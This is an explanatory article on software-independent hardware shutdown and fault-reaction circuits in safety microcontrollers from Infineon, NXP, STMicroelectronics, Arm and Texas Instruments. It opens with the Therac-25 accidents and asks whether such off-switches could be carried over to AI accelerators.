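# Hardware shutdown and fault response that does not depend on software, from safety microcontrollers to AI accelerators

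## Why a shutdown path is kept separate from software

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with machines that can hurt people when their control electronics go wrong. Cars, industrial robots and infusion pumps run on microcontrollers, small single-chip computers that read sensors, execute a program and drive motors, valves or heaters. Chips made for such work usually contain circuits that detect faults and can switch off, or "trip", the outputs without software.

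The same idea has come up for AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as data-centre GPUs. A shutdown that works whatever software the chip is running would be useful there too, but the operator may not want it to work. The operator is whoever runs the accelerators and controls their software, power and premises. Makers of safety-critical machines have mostly had to worry about accidents, and their practice is the place to start.

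### Faults, hazards and the time between them

*Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chipmaker Microchip, describes a fault as an abnormal condition that makes an element of a system fail. A failure is the resulting loss of function. If a cracked solder joint on an electric heater's temperature sensor freezes the reading, the crack is the fault and the frozen reading is the failure. If the heater keeps heating as a result, it is a hazard, a potential source of harm. The safe state is the condition of the outputs in which the fault can no longer cause that harm, which for the heater means power off. Switching off is not always safe, because a car that loses its steering assistance halfway round a bend has not reached a safe state.

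Infineon's *32-bit TriCore™ AURIX™ TC3xx microcontroller*, an introduction to safety for users of that chip family, divides faults into random and systematic. Random faults occur only in hardware, such as when an alpha particle or a neutron flips a stored bit. Systematic faults are mistakes in design or manufacture, and they can occur in hardware or software. Every copy of a program carries the same mistakes, so a second processor running the same program offers no protection against them.

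How fast a protection must act depends on the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, defines it, as *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) recounts, as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The definition supposes that nothing intervenes. Any protection then has to satisfy a simple inequality:

**fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval**

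The reaction time runs until the outputs have reached the safe state, so it includes the milliseconds that a relay needs to open. Detecting the fault is often the larger problem. If a program tests for a fault every 10 milliseconds, the fault may go undetected for almost that long, and if it can cause harm within 10 milliseconds, there may be no time left to react. Texas Instruments therefore tells users of one of its microcontrollers to match the frequency of their checks to the time between a fault and the harm it can cause. Infineon reports detection times on the order of microseconds for the hardware monitors in its own chips, but this figure does not include the reaction time.

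The fault tolerant time interval, on the right-hand side of the inequality, is uncertain. Carmakers can record the moment of a fault exactly, but according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* they still rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. A shutdown that finishes well within the limit allows for error in that judgement.

### What an interrupt handler needs in order to work

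The obvious way to respond to a fault is in software. A fault-detecting circuit called a monitor, such as a comparator that checks a voltage, sends the processor an interrupt. The processor stops its current task and runs a short routine, called the handler, that switches the outputs off. This is quick on a healthy chip and good enough for many faults.

An interrupt handler is a weak last defence because it needs so much of the chip to be healthy. The processor may have hung while waiting for a reply from another part of the chip, or the program may have masked interrupts, as programs routinely do for short stretches. If the oscillator stops, the processor has no clock and executes no further instructions. The outputs may then stay as they were, which can leave a motor's power switch stuck on. The processor also needs working memory to look up the handler's address in a table and save its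 place in the interrupted program, and a corrupted table sends it to the wrong address. Finally, the handler is itself a program that seldom runs in normal service, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed for years until a real fault occurs.

The problems that can keep a software shutdown handler from running tend to occur together with the fault that calls for the shutdown. For example, a failing supply voltage can upset the processor and endanger the motor at the same moment. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats both a function and its protection. The handler is still useful because it can record what happened, bring a machine down gently or ignore a false alarm, all of which a simple circuit does badly. But it needs a backup circuit that turns the outputs off whether or not the handler runs.

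### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven machines.

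The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, it produced a fairly weak beam, which magnets spread over a safe area. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about a hundred times greater, because the beam struck a target and then passed through a metal cone, the flattener, that absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it reached the patient at nearly full strength.

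Makers of such machines traditionally prevented this with interlocks, electromechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the turntable is in the correct position. AECL and a French partner had built the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a minicomputer to older accelerators that could run without one, and had kept the older hardware protection, including interlocks. The Therac-20 also had separate circuits to monitor the scanning of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware, replacing many interlocks with software checks. One person had written the software in assembly language over several years. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors, but it assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

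On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned the cursor to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, about the time the software took to set the machine's bending magnets. The software was supposed to check for edits during that time, but it cleared the relevant flag too early, during the first of several delays, and missed the change. A separate task running at the same time read the new letter and positioned the turntable for electrons, while the beam stayed set for X-rays.

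The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the radiation had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. The operator, who was used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient a second time. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Based on later simulations, he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, on an area about a centimetre across. He died five months after the accident. The same malfunction occurred during another patient's treatment at the clinic on 11 April, and that patient died within three weeks.

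AECL corrected that error, but a different one caused the accident at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During set-up, the program added one to a variable on every pass through a test routine, and checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte, which can count no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator gave the "set" command on one of those passes. The patient should have received 86 rads in all and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

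The strongest evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-20, whose software contained the same error that killed two patients in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. He traced the trips to the students' erratic editing at the console, which triggered the same error. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so for years the fault had been only a nuisance. The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 used in Tyler differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but such a close comparison is rare in accident history.

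The Therac-25 had an automatic shutdown in software, which cut the high voltage after three consecutive high readings from the chambers in the beam. This took 300 milliseconds, and the overdoses at Tyler arrived within that time, so the reaction was too slow to satisfy the inequality above. AECL's repair included a new circuit board that blocked the beam after a single high pulse, independently of the software, as well as a separate position sensor on the turntable and a hardware interlock. Canada's radiation regulator had asked for an independent check of the turntable in November 1985, before the deaths in Tyler, but AECL had not installed one. According to Leveson and Turner, the US Food and Drug Administration had concluded by February 1987 that software alone could not assure the machine's safe operation.

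Leveson and Turner argue that a software bug alone does not explain the patients' deaths. AECL was slow to follow up reports of injuries, the error messages were cryptic, and operators had come to believe that an overdose was almost impossible. They still advise designers to keep the standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and add that software often controls the interlocks that remain. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that this was still the case three decades after the accidents.

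### What the standards require

Two standards govern most of this work today. One of them, IEC 61508, covers safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. It requires developers to specify what each safety function must do and how reliably it must do it, on a scale of four safety integrity levels. They must also guard against both design mistakes and random breakdowns. An IEC overview (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. This safety function must meet level 2 and cut the risk by a factor of 150.

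ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to road vehicles. The developer rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it, then uses these ratings to assign a level from A to D, with D the most stringent. That level determines which requirements in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) apply. The protection has to detect the fault and react within the fault-tolerant time interval.

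Neither standard requires the shutdown to be a circuit. Both allow programmable parts in a safety function if the developer can show that they are reliable enough, so a buyer cannot tell from a high integrity level whether code has to run when the fault occurs. Hardware can also contain design mistakes. If the specification gives the wrong threshold, a circuit built to it will trip at the wrong threshold. The IEC overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44 per cent of them to the specification.

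### Three questions for any shutdown mechanism

A shutdown mechanism has run-time independence if it can act without executing any instructions at the moment of the fault. The circuit board that AECL added to the Therac-25 had this property, but an interrupt handler cannot have it because it is code.

A mechanism has configuration independence if no software or firmware can switch it off, retune it or redirect it. (Firmware is the replaceable programming of the small processors that manage a chip or a board.) This property is easily confused with run-time independence, which is much more common. A comparator can trip a motor in under a microsecond with no instruction executed, yet take its threshold from a register that the program wrote at start-up. The fault collection unit, which receives a chip's alarms and starts the reaction chosen for each, also acts without software but depends on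 settings that software wrote. Manufacturers have good reason to build chips this way, since one design has to serve many products with different limits.

Whether the person who holds the device can defeat the shutdown path depends on what they can do with screwdrivers, soldering irons and control of the power supply, not on code.

A thermal fuse is a small sealed part in a hair dryer or coffee machine that permanently cuts off the heating element if the appliance overheats. In one common type, a pellet melts at a set temperature and releases a spring, which pulls the contacts apart. Heat triggers the fuse directly, so it needs no software to act. Software can't disable it either, because it has no register or data connection, and the manufacturer fixed its melting point when choosing the pellet. Infineon counts fuses in general as inherently fail-safe devices. However, a thermal fuse responds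 only to overheating and works only once.

Anyone who opens the appliance can bridge the fuse with a few centimetres of wire, and the heater will run as before. This hardly matters in a kitchen, because the fuse protects the owner, who gains nothing by removing it. But the operator of a data centre may gain a great deal from removing an off-switch, and has engineers on the premises who could do it.

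## How monitors report faults and how the chip chooses a reaction

A thermal fuse is a single part that both senses heat and cuts the current. Safety microcontrollers divide these two jobs between the monitors and the fault collection unit. In Infineon's AURIX TC3xx, a family of chips for uses such as power steering and the motor drives of electric cars, the fault collection unit is called the Safety Management Unit (SMU).

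### What each monitor compares and what it misses

Processors are hard to monitor because their correct output depends on the program they are running. The TC3xx therefore uses lockstep, in which a second processor, the checker core, executes the same instructions as the first, and a comparator raises an alarm if their outputs differ. The checker runs two clock cycles behind, and the circuit realigns the results before comparing them. A voltage dip therefore affects the two cores at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same wrong result in both. For the same reason, according to Infineon's *Safe application development for AURIX™ Application Kit TC3xx Safety* (2024), the checker sits in a different area of the silicon. The comparator could also fail, so a background test continually injects faults into its inputs to confirm that it still detects them.

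Lockstep cannot catch a programming mistake, because both cores run the same program. It also doesn't cover parts of the chip that exist only once. On the TC3xx, these include the processor's memories, which use error-correcting codes instead, and the system timer, which operating systems use to schedule tasks. Infineon leaves it to the application software to check this timer against another. Depending on the model, up to four processors have a checker core, and the others rely on software that tests the processor it is running on.

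Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, so that any two valid patterns differ in several bits. The smallest such difference is the code's Hamming distance. A toy code that stores every bit four times has only two valid patterns, 0000 and 1111, so its distance is four. If the memory stores 0000 and one bit flips, giving 0001, the circuit can restore 0000, the nearer valid pattern. After two flips the memory holds 0011, which is equally far from both, so the circuit can detect the error but not correct it. After three flips it holds 0111, and the circuit wrongly "corrects" this to 1111.

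Real codes need far fewer check bits but have the same kind of limit. The working memory of the TC3xx corrects one wrong bit and detects two. Its program memory uses a code with a distance of six, which corrects two wrong bits in a 256-bit block and detects three. A fault in the address circuits can also fetch the wrong word along with the check bits that match it. The error-correcting code cannot detect this error, so the working memory has additional circuits that detect address errors.

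A clock monitor needs a second clock for comparison. The TC3xx compares its main clock, which it derives from an external crystal, with a backup oscillator on the chip. One monitor counts the backup cycles that fit into 512 cycles of the main clock. If the backup clock runs at 100 MHz and the main clock at 200 MHz, the count is 256. If the main clock slows to 100 MHz, the 512 cycles take twice as long and the count rises to 512. The monitor raises an alarm when the count exceeds a configurable limit. If the main clock stops, the 512 cycles never finish, so a separate "clock alive" monitor covers that case. Both monitors check the clock near its source, so neither detects a faulty divider further along that sends one part of the chip the wrong frequency. Infineon leaves that check to software as well.

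The TC3xx has two sets of voltage monitors. The primary monitors reset the chip directly if any of three supplies falls too low for it to work correctly. The secondary monitors check five supplies for voltages that are too high or too low, and send alarms to the SMU. Infineon's *32-bit microcontrollers* describes how software can change the secondary monitors' limits by writing to registers. In Infineon's example code, a test routine sets an overvoltage limit to zero, so that the normal voltage sets off the alarm, and then restores the limit. A program with this access can also set a limit so loosely that the alarm never goes off. Even with the right limits, an alarm does not protect the chip from a voltage high enough to damage it, so Infineon requires an overvoltage monitor outside the chip.

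Two temperature sensors, one near the power circuits and one near the processors, raise an alarm if the chip becomes too hot or too cold. They sit close to the areas that are normally warmest, so they may respond late to a short circuit elsewhere.

A watchdog timer detects a program that has hung. The program must restart the timer at regular intervals, and if it does not, the timer runs out and raises an alarm. Each processor on the TC3xx has its own watchdog, and the chip has another for shared resources. A watchdog checks only that the program reaches the restart instruction in time, so it will not detect a program that calculates the wrong motor current but keeps to its schedule.

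### The single-point and latent fault metrics

ISO 26262 requires developers to work out how much the monitors miss. The calculation starts with failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation, so if 100,000 chips rated at 1 FIT each run for 10,000 hours, one should fail.

The single-point fault metric concerns faults that can cause harm by themselves, either because no monitor covers them or because the monitor misses them. The latent fault metric concerns faults that do no harm at first and stay hidden until a second fault occurs. A broken lockstep comparator is a typical latent fault. The chip works normally without it, perhaps for years, but then nothing detects a fault in the processor. The metrics are:

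**single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of undetected faults that cause harm alone ÷ total failure rate)**

**latent fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults ÷ rate of all faults that do not cause harm alone)**

A hypothetical chip has a total failure rate of 500 FIT, of which 300 come from the memory, 150 from the processor and 50 from the monitors. In this example, any memory or processor fault could cause harm if it went undetected. If error correction misses 0.5 per cent of the memory faults and lockstep misses 1 per cent of the processor faults, each leaves 1.5 FIT undetected. The single-point fault metric is then 1 − 3/500, or 99.4 per cent.

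The 50 FIT of monitor faults cannot cause harm alone. If a test at start-up finds 90 per cent of them, 5 FIT remain latent, and the latent fault metric is 1 − 5/497, or 99.0 per cent. For level D, ISO 26262 sets targets of at least 99 per cent for the single-point metric and 90 per cent for the latent one, so this chip meets both. Without the start-up test, all 50 FIT would be latent, and the latent fault metric would drop to 89.9 per cent, below the 90 per cent target.

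Start-up tests are therefore very important in these designs. One test on the TC3xx shifts randomised patterns through the digital circuits and condenses the results into a signature, which software must compare with the expected value. It normally takes less than 6 milliseconds and covers most of the digital monitoring circuits, but memory and analogue circuits need separate tests. Infineon accepts testing some monitors only at start-up if the chip then runs for a limited time, such as 12 hours in a car or 24 hours in a domestic appliance.

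Infineon claims that the SMU and the monitors together detect and report more than 99 per cent of the chip's critical failure modes within the fault-tolerant time interval. This figure covers detecting and reporting a fault, not making the machine safe. The two metrics also count only random hardware faults, so they exclude programming mistakes such as forgetting to enable an alarm. In that case, the chip does nothing about the fault even if the monitor works perfectly.

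### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose two bits flip in one word of the working memory. The error-correcting circuit cannot repair the word, so it sends an uncorrectable-error alarm to the SMU, which sets a flag for this alarm in a status register. The flag is "sticky", meaning it stays set after the fault has passed and through an ordinary reset, so software can read it after a restart to find out what went wrong. A power-on reset clears the flag, and software can too.

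The settings for that alarm then determine the reaction. Infineon gives the following options:

| Reaction | Effect | Must code run at the moment of the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | One or more processors run a handler | Yes |
| Non-maskable interrupt | Processors run a handler that the program cannot postpone | Yes |
| Processor reset | One or more processors restart | No |
| Application or system reset | The processors and the circuits around them restart | No |
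| Port emergency stop | Selected output pins switch to a preset state | No |
| Error pin | The chip signals a fault to an outside circuit | No |

The last four have run-time independence. A reset needs no code to begin, but the chip then restarts into the same program, and a permanent fault may trigger another reset. Designers can combine reactions. For example, one alarm can both reset the chip and activate the error pin. In Infineon's example software, every lockstep alarm activates the error pin.

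The error pin can signal a fault in one of three ways. The simplest is a fixed level, with a low voltage for a fault, but a pin stuck at the healthy level hides every later fault. The second uses two pins that should always carry opposite values. The third is a timed signal on one pin that keeps changing while the chip is healthy, so a stuck pin looks like a fault. Infineon recommends the timed signal for use with its own power-supply chip.

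### When the reaction does not happen

An interrupt has no effect if the processor cannot run the handler, so the SMU has a recovery timer. Infineon's *SMU Safety and security alarm management unit* (2024), a set of training slides on the newer TC4x family, gives an example in which the processor has hung. A monitor raises an alarm, and the SMU sends a non-maskable interrupt and starts the recovery timer. The processor never stops the timer, so the timer runs out and raises a second alarm. This alarm activates the error pin, and an external device resets the chip.

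The TC3xx has two recovery timers, and each can serve up to four alarms. Infineon tells users to connect the timers to the watchdogs. When a watchdog times out, the program gets a non-maskable interrupt and a short warning period. If the program does not stop the recovery timer in that time, the SMU resets the chip and activates the error pin.

This arrangement lets software respond first without making safety depend on it, but stopping the timer proves only that some code has executed the stop command. If a handler stops the timer and then fails to switch off the motor, the timer gives no further protection.

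The SMU can also fail, so Infineon built it in two parts. SMU_core handles most alarms. SMU_stdby is physically separate from SMU_core and has a different design, its own clock and its own power supply. If SMU_core receives an alarm and does not produce the reaction that software configured, a circuit sends an "alive" alarm to SMU_stdby. The circuit also sends this alarm if software orders an emergency stop or an error signal and nothing happens, or if the settings for an alarm change while SMU_core is processing it. Until software switches SMU_core from its start state to its run state, the circuit checks only watchdog and recovery-timer alarms.

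SMU_stdby also receives the voltage and temperature alarms, in parallel with SMU_core, and can signal a clock failure. Losing the clock or power supply could disable the processor and SMU_core together.

The standby unit, SMU_stdby, can react only by ceasing to drive the error pins, which leaves them electrically floating. An outside circuit must treat this as a fault. The reaction works whatever the pins' normal settings are, but software chooses whether SMU_stdby reacts at all. Software must also test the alive alarm at least once per driving cycle by triggering it and checking that SMU_stdby receives it.

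The alive alarm compares what SMU_core did with what software configured it to do, so it does not reveal missing settings. If software has disabled the reaction to an alarm, SMU_core is correct to do nothing, and no alive alarm follows.

### What a reset leaves switched off

When a TC3xx starts or resets, every alarm reaction is disabled except the one for a watchdog time-out, according to Infineon. The error signal is off too, and software has to connect it to its pin by writing to a register. An uncorrectable memory error only sets a flag until software enables the reaction to it.

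The SMU can therefore carry out several of its reactions, such as stopping a motor, without executing any instructions, but only if software has already configured it to do so.

Infineon's start-up procedure shows how much of the protection depends on software. Lockstep is optional, and a header in the chip's flash memory has a bit to turn it on or off for each processor that supports it. At start-up, the first processor runs the manufacturer's boot program and then the customer's start-up code, which tests the secondary voltage monitors, sets up the clocks, tests the alive alarm and enables the alarms that the product needs. The customer's code must also re-enable any alarms it switched off while setting up the clocks. If it failed to do so, the chip would run normally but would not respond to some clock faults.

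Reactions are better left off at first because a clock that has not yet settled could trigger an alarm, and if that alarm reset the chip, the chip might never finish starting. Infineon also says that software must not operate the machine's actuators until the tests have succeeded. If the designer follows this rule, the outputs are already in a safe state when a fault occurs during start-up. A disabled alarm becomes dangerous later, if the program starts the motor without enabling it.

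The exception for watchdogs offers limited protection. The first processor's watchdog and the shared one start automatically after a reset, but the other processors start halted with their watchdogs off. Each processor can also disable its own watchdog, so a faulty program could turn off the timer meant to detect that it has hung.

Software can also take the chip out of normal run mode, the only mode Infineon's safety concept covers. Infineon leaves it to the system designer to make the other modes safe. In standby mode, no safety mechanisms are active, but the processors are off and the pins return to their default state. Sleep mode is more of a concern. The processors stop executing code, the safety mechanisms in the sleeping parts of the chip stop working, and the output pins keep the values the program last gave them, so a pin that is holding a heater on will keep it on.

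### Fault collection units from other makers

NXP and STMicroelectronics call their unit the fault collection and control unit (FCCU). In STMicroelectronics' SR5E1 chips for electric vehicles, it has about 80 inputs. STMicroelectronics' *SR5 E1 line* (2024) explains that the FCCU can put the chip into a safe state and control the error pins without the processor. Here, too, the user must configure a reaction for each input before the safety application starts, and by default a fault does not reset the chip.

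A separate supervision unit backs up the FCCU in case it fails. The supervision unit starts a counter when an enabled fault arrives and forces a reset if the FCCU does not react before the counter reaches its limit. It needs no configuration, whereas software has to configure Infineon's SMU_stdby to react. But the supervision unit covers only the faults that software has enabled, so neither unit can make up for a missing setting.

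Some of the FCCU's inputs report changes to the chip's protection. One raises an alarm if a pair of processors enters or leaves lockstep, and another if debugging signals appear unexpectedly. These alarms could reveal a program that weakens the protection at runtime. Like the FCCU's other inputs, they have no effect unless the user has configured a reaction to them.

STMicroelectronics requires users to run a software test of the path from the monitors to the reaction, and assumes that they do this at least once every 12 hours. For some monitors, the test cannot cover the whole path. The company also recommends keeping every fault flag set until software clears it, because the flag for a brief fault could otherwise disappear before the program responds.

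Arm, which designs processors and other circuits that chipmakers build into their own products, calls its version the Fault Management Unit (FMU). It is meant for larger chips with many separate blocks, so it uses several units arranged in a tree. In RD-Aspen, an Arm design for vehicles, units close to the monitored blocks pass faults up to a root unit, which combines them into one signal for critical faults and another for non-critical faults. Another circuit, the Safety Status Unit, uses these signals to change the system's safety state and notify an external safety manager.

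The FMU can also escalate repeated faults by treating the next non-critical fault as critical once the count passes a threshold. This is useful for a memory that keeps correcting single-bit errors, which may mean it is wearing out. But Arm's *Fault Management Unit (FMU)* describes firmware functions that enable or disable individual fault records, set the threshold and turn escalation on or off. For some unit types, firmware also decides which faults count as critical. A key register protects certain settings, but firmware can unlock it.

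Arm's firmware also records faults in a queue, but it drops some without warning if they arrive faster than it can process them. Arm therefore reserves these notifications for logging and diagnosis. Its documentation is less clear about whether the critical signal also depends on the firmware. It describes combining the faults as the FMU's own job, but in its step-by-step account, the root unit sends the signal only after the firmware has finished processing the fault. If that is the actual order, this response would lack run-time independence.

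Infineon's newer TC4x family duplicates more of the SMU. It has two identical safety alarm handlers that both receive every safety alarm, according to Infineon's *Functional overview*. Software configures each handler separately, and each has its own access protection, so a stray write that disables an alarm in one leaves the other's settings intact. A third handler deals with security alarms and can respond by locking the chip's debug keys. All three can send alive alarms to a standby unit, which again has its own clock and power supply.

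The two safety handlers have the same design, so any mistake in that design affects both. They also share a single circuit for requesting a port emergency stop. With two handlers, a single bad write can't disable an alarm completely, but software still chooses the reactions in both.

### How far register locks help

The TC3xx protects the SMU's settings in several ways, the first of which is a password on the SMU's configuration registers. To change a setting, a program supplies the password, writes the new value and turns the protection back on. Software can get the password, and in Infineon's example code it does so by calling a function. The password is a sensible precaution against a malfunctioning program that writes to random addresses, because such a program is unlikely to complete the sequence by chance. It does not stop a program written to change the setting.

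The SMU also has its own lock. The example code first tests that this lock works, then opens it to choose which alarms trigger a port emergency stop, and then applies what it calls a temporary lock. Infineon says the lock protects against "unintended modification", which is a narrower aim than stopping an attacker.

Settings can also change without software writing to them, such as when a particle flips a bit in a register. The TC3xx stores safety-related settings in special flip-flops (circuits that each hold one bit) that raise an alarm if a bit flips. At start-up, the application software should also calculate a checksum over the safety registers and compare it with a stored value. Both checks detect departures from the settings the programmer chose, so they will pass if the programmer left an alarm off on purpose or forgot about it when calculating the stored value.

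Other microcontrollers have a stronger lock for some registers. Microchip's *Register Locking* describes a chip with two types of lock. The first type protects settings such as those for the clock, and software can open and close it repeatedly. Once software closes the second type, only a reset can open it. Microchip uses the second type for registers such as those that assign signals to pins, but not for a fault collection unit.

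A one-way lock on alarm settings would close much of the gap. If start-up code enabled the alarms and then set the lock, no later program could disable them, whether by mistake or because an attacker had broken in over a network. An attacker would have to reset the chip to release the lock, and the start-up code would then enable the alarms again.

The start-up code would remain a weak point. A reset opens the lock, so the first program to run afterwards chooses the settings. Anyone who can replace that program can leave the alarms disabled and then lock those settings in place. A carmaker writes or approves the start-up code and wants the alarms to work, so its main concern is mistakes. But the lock offers no protection against someone who controls the start-up code and wants the shutdown to fail.

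## How a fault signal forces the outputs off

An alarm makes a machine safe only if it changes the voltages on the chip's output pins. In a motor drive, the output stage, the last circuit before those pins, is usually a timer. Chipmakers build a trip circuit into the timer so that a fault signal can override its normal output. In some designs, the signal goes from the monitor to the timer without passing through a fault collection unit.

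### Pulse-width modulation and the half-bridge

A motor drive controls power by pulse-width modulation (PWM), which means switching the supply fully on and off thousands of times a second and varying how long it stays on in each period. A timer counts from zero to a top value, and its output stays high while the count is below a number that the program has written to a register. If the top value is 1,000 and the number is 300, the output is high for 30 per cent of the time. The timer runs independently of the program, so if the processor hangs, the motor keeps receiving power at the last setting.

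The switches are power transistors arranged in pairs called half-bridges. The two transistors sit in series across the supply, and the motor winding connects to the point between them. The high-side transistor connects the winding to the positive terminal, and the low-side transistor connects it to the negative terminal. If both conduct at once, they short-circuit the supply, so the timer leaves a short gap, called the dead time, between turning one off and turning the other on. A three-phase motor needs three half-bridges, and therefore six transistors and six PWM signals.

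### The trip-zone in Texas Instruments' C2000 chips

Texas Instruments' C2000 microcontrollers, which drive motors and power converters, have several PWM modules. Each module produces two outputs, enough for one half-bridge, and contains a circuit called the trip-zone that can override both.

The trip-zone has six inputs, and a low voltage on any of them signals a fault. Texas Instruments (2021) lists their sources for one group of C2000 chips. Three come from the chip's pins, so an outside circuit can trip the motor. One signals an error in the circuit that reads the motor's position sensor, and another signals a failed clock. The sixth becomes active when a debugger halts the processor, because the timer might otherwise keep driving the motor while an engineer inspects the program. Signals from the chip's comparators, which detect excessive current or voltage, reach the trip-zone by a separate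 route. Software selects which of these signals each PWM module responds to.

Software also chooses how long a trip lasts. A one-shot trip, which Texas Instruments intends for serious faults such as short circuits, holds the outputs in their tripped state until a program clears it. A cycle-by-cycle trip is for limiting current. Texas Instruments' *Drive Outputs Low for an ePWM Cycle Upon Trip Condition* explains that the outputs return to normal when the timer's count next reaches zero or its top value, depending on the setting. If a motor draws too much current while starting under a heavy load, cycle-by-cycle trips can cut each pulse short, which holds the current near the limit without stopping the motor.

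For each output, software then selects one of four actions. The right-hand column below assumes a transistor that a high voltage turns on.

| Action | At the pin | At the transistor |
|---|---|---|
| High impedance | The chip stops driving the pin | Off, if a resistor on the board pulls the line low |
| Force high | The pin goes high | On |
| Force low | The pin goes low | Off |
| No change | The PWM signal continues | Keeps switching |

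Forcing an output high can be correct, because some driver circuits invert the signal and some faults require turning a transistor on. "No change" suits an output that drives something harmless, such as an indicator lamp. On a motor output, this setting leaves the motor running even after the trip-zone detects a fault.

The trip-zone carries out the chosen action immediately. It also sets a flag and, if software has enabled this, sends the processor an interrupt. The outputs have already changed by the time the interrupt handler runs, so a slow handler does not delay the action.

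Most digital circuits sample their inputs on each tick of a clock, so they cannot respond if the clock stops. The trip-zone has an asynchronous path that does not need the clock. According to Texas Instruments (2020), a valid fault signal can trip the outputs even when clocks are missing, provided that software has configured the inputs appropriately. Designers can choose to synchronise the incoming signals to the clock and filter them digitally, but either step would make the trip depend on the clock again.

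The latches that record a trip are less independent of the timer's clock. A fault signal must last at least three clock cycles, or 30 nanoseconds at 100 MHz, to set them reliably. A shorter pulse should still trip the outputs through the asynchronous path, but only while it lasts.

This limit suggests that the latches need a running clock. If so, a trip during a clock failure lasts only as long as the fault signal. An overcurrent signal disappears soon after the transistors turn off, and the outputs could then return to whatever state the stopped timer had left them in. A designer who relies on the asynchronous path for overcurrent should therefore also connect the clock-failure input.

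### The break inputs in STMicroelectronics' STM32 chips

STMicroelectronics' general-purpose STM32 microcontrollers have a similar circuit, called the break function. The company's *How to use PWM shutdown for motor control and digital power conversion* (2025) describes two break inputs, BRK and BRK2, on the timers meant for motor control, although some models have only one break input.

Comparators and external pins can feed either input. BRK also responds to system faults: a failed clock, a low supply voltage, an uncorrectable error in the flash memory, an error in the working memory, and a processor that has locked up. A processor locks up and stops executing the program if a serious error occurs while it is already handling one. An OR gate combines all these signals, so any one of them can stop the outputs. The circuit is much simpler than the alarm routing on Infineon's AURIX chips,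 where software assigns a separate reaction to each alarm.

The output that sends a fault signal and the input that receives it must use the same polarity, meaning whether a high or a low voltage indicates a fault. Software sets this polarity for many of the signals. Some configuration mistakes are harmless because the developer finds them on the first day. For example, the chip connects a timer's break input to ground internally when the break pin is not in use. If software has set the timer to treat a low voltage as a fault, the timer detects a permanent fault and the motor never starts. Failing to enable the break function is more dangerous, because the motor runs normally until there is a real fault.

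BRK2 can only make the outputs inactive, which opens the transistors. BRK can force each output to a level the designer chose in advance, on or off, and it overrides BRK2 if both are active. STMicroelectronics explains why both exist with the example of a three-phase permanent-magnet motor.

If the current is too high, BRK2 opens all six transistors and cuts the motor off from the supply. But a spinning permanent-magnet motor is also a generator, and its current can still flow through the diodes alongside the open transistors and charge the capacitor across the supply. At high speed this can push the voltage above the capacitor's rating. BRK therefore responds to overvoltage by closing the three low-side transistors. This connects the windings to one another, so the current circulates in the motor instead of charging the capacitor.

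An overcurrent trip on a fast-turning motor may itself cause the voltage to rise, and the drive must then switch from six open transistors to three closed ones. This explains why BRK has the higher priority. The safe state for this motor therefore depends on its speed and on the fault, so "off" is too simple a description.

STMicroelectronics shows how one chip with seven comparators can protect two motors. Three comparators monitor the first motor's phase currents and drive the BRK2 input on that motor's timer, and three more do the same for the second motor. The seventh monitors the shared supply voltage and drives the BRK inputs on both timers.

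The two reactions differ in how much they need the clock. In the chips covered by STMicroelectronics' *STM32L4x6 Reference Manual*, the break first makes the outputs inactive, even if the oscillator has stopped. If the timer still has a clock, the circuit then waits for the dead time and drives the outputs to their chosen levels. Without a clock, the sequence ends after the first step, with all six transistors open. Opening all six is the right response to overcurrent but the wrong one when the motor is charging the supply capacitor, so the overvoltage protection in this example still depends on a working clock.

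On some STM32 chips, the break pin can also work as an output. When a comparator inside the chip detects a fault, the chip pulls the pin low so that other microcontrollers on the same wire can stop their outputs. Driver chips with their own comparators can protect the transistors directly and send an error signal to the break pin. STMicroelectronics suggests combining the internal and external comparators so that either one can stop the motor.

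### Port emergency stop in Infineon's AURIX chips

The trip-zone and the break function act inside the timer, while port emergency stop, one of the alarm reactions on the AURIX TC3xx, acts on the pins. According to Infineon, when an alarm triggers it, the selected pins immediately switch from outputs to inputs. The chip no longer drives them, and the port's configuration and the circuit on the board determine the level of each line. Port emergency stop works regardless of which circuit was driving the pin, so it can stop a heater or a valve that has no PWM timer.

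Software has to enable the emergency stop separately for each pin and choose which alarms trigger it. Infineon's demonstration uses an LED that is on when its pin is low. The program enables the emergency stop for that pin and sets the lockstep alarms of four processors to trigger the stop. When a user injects a lockstep fault, the pin goes high and the LED turns off without any software running.

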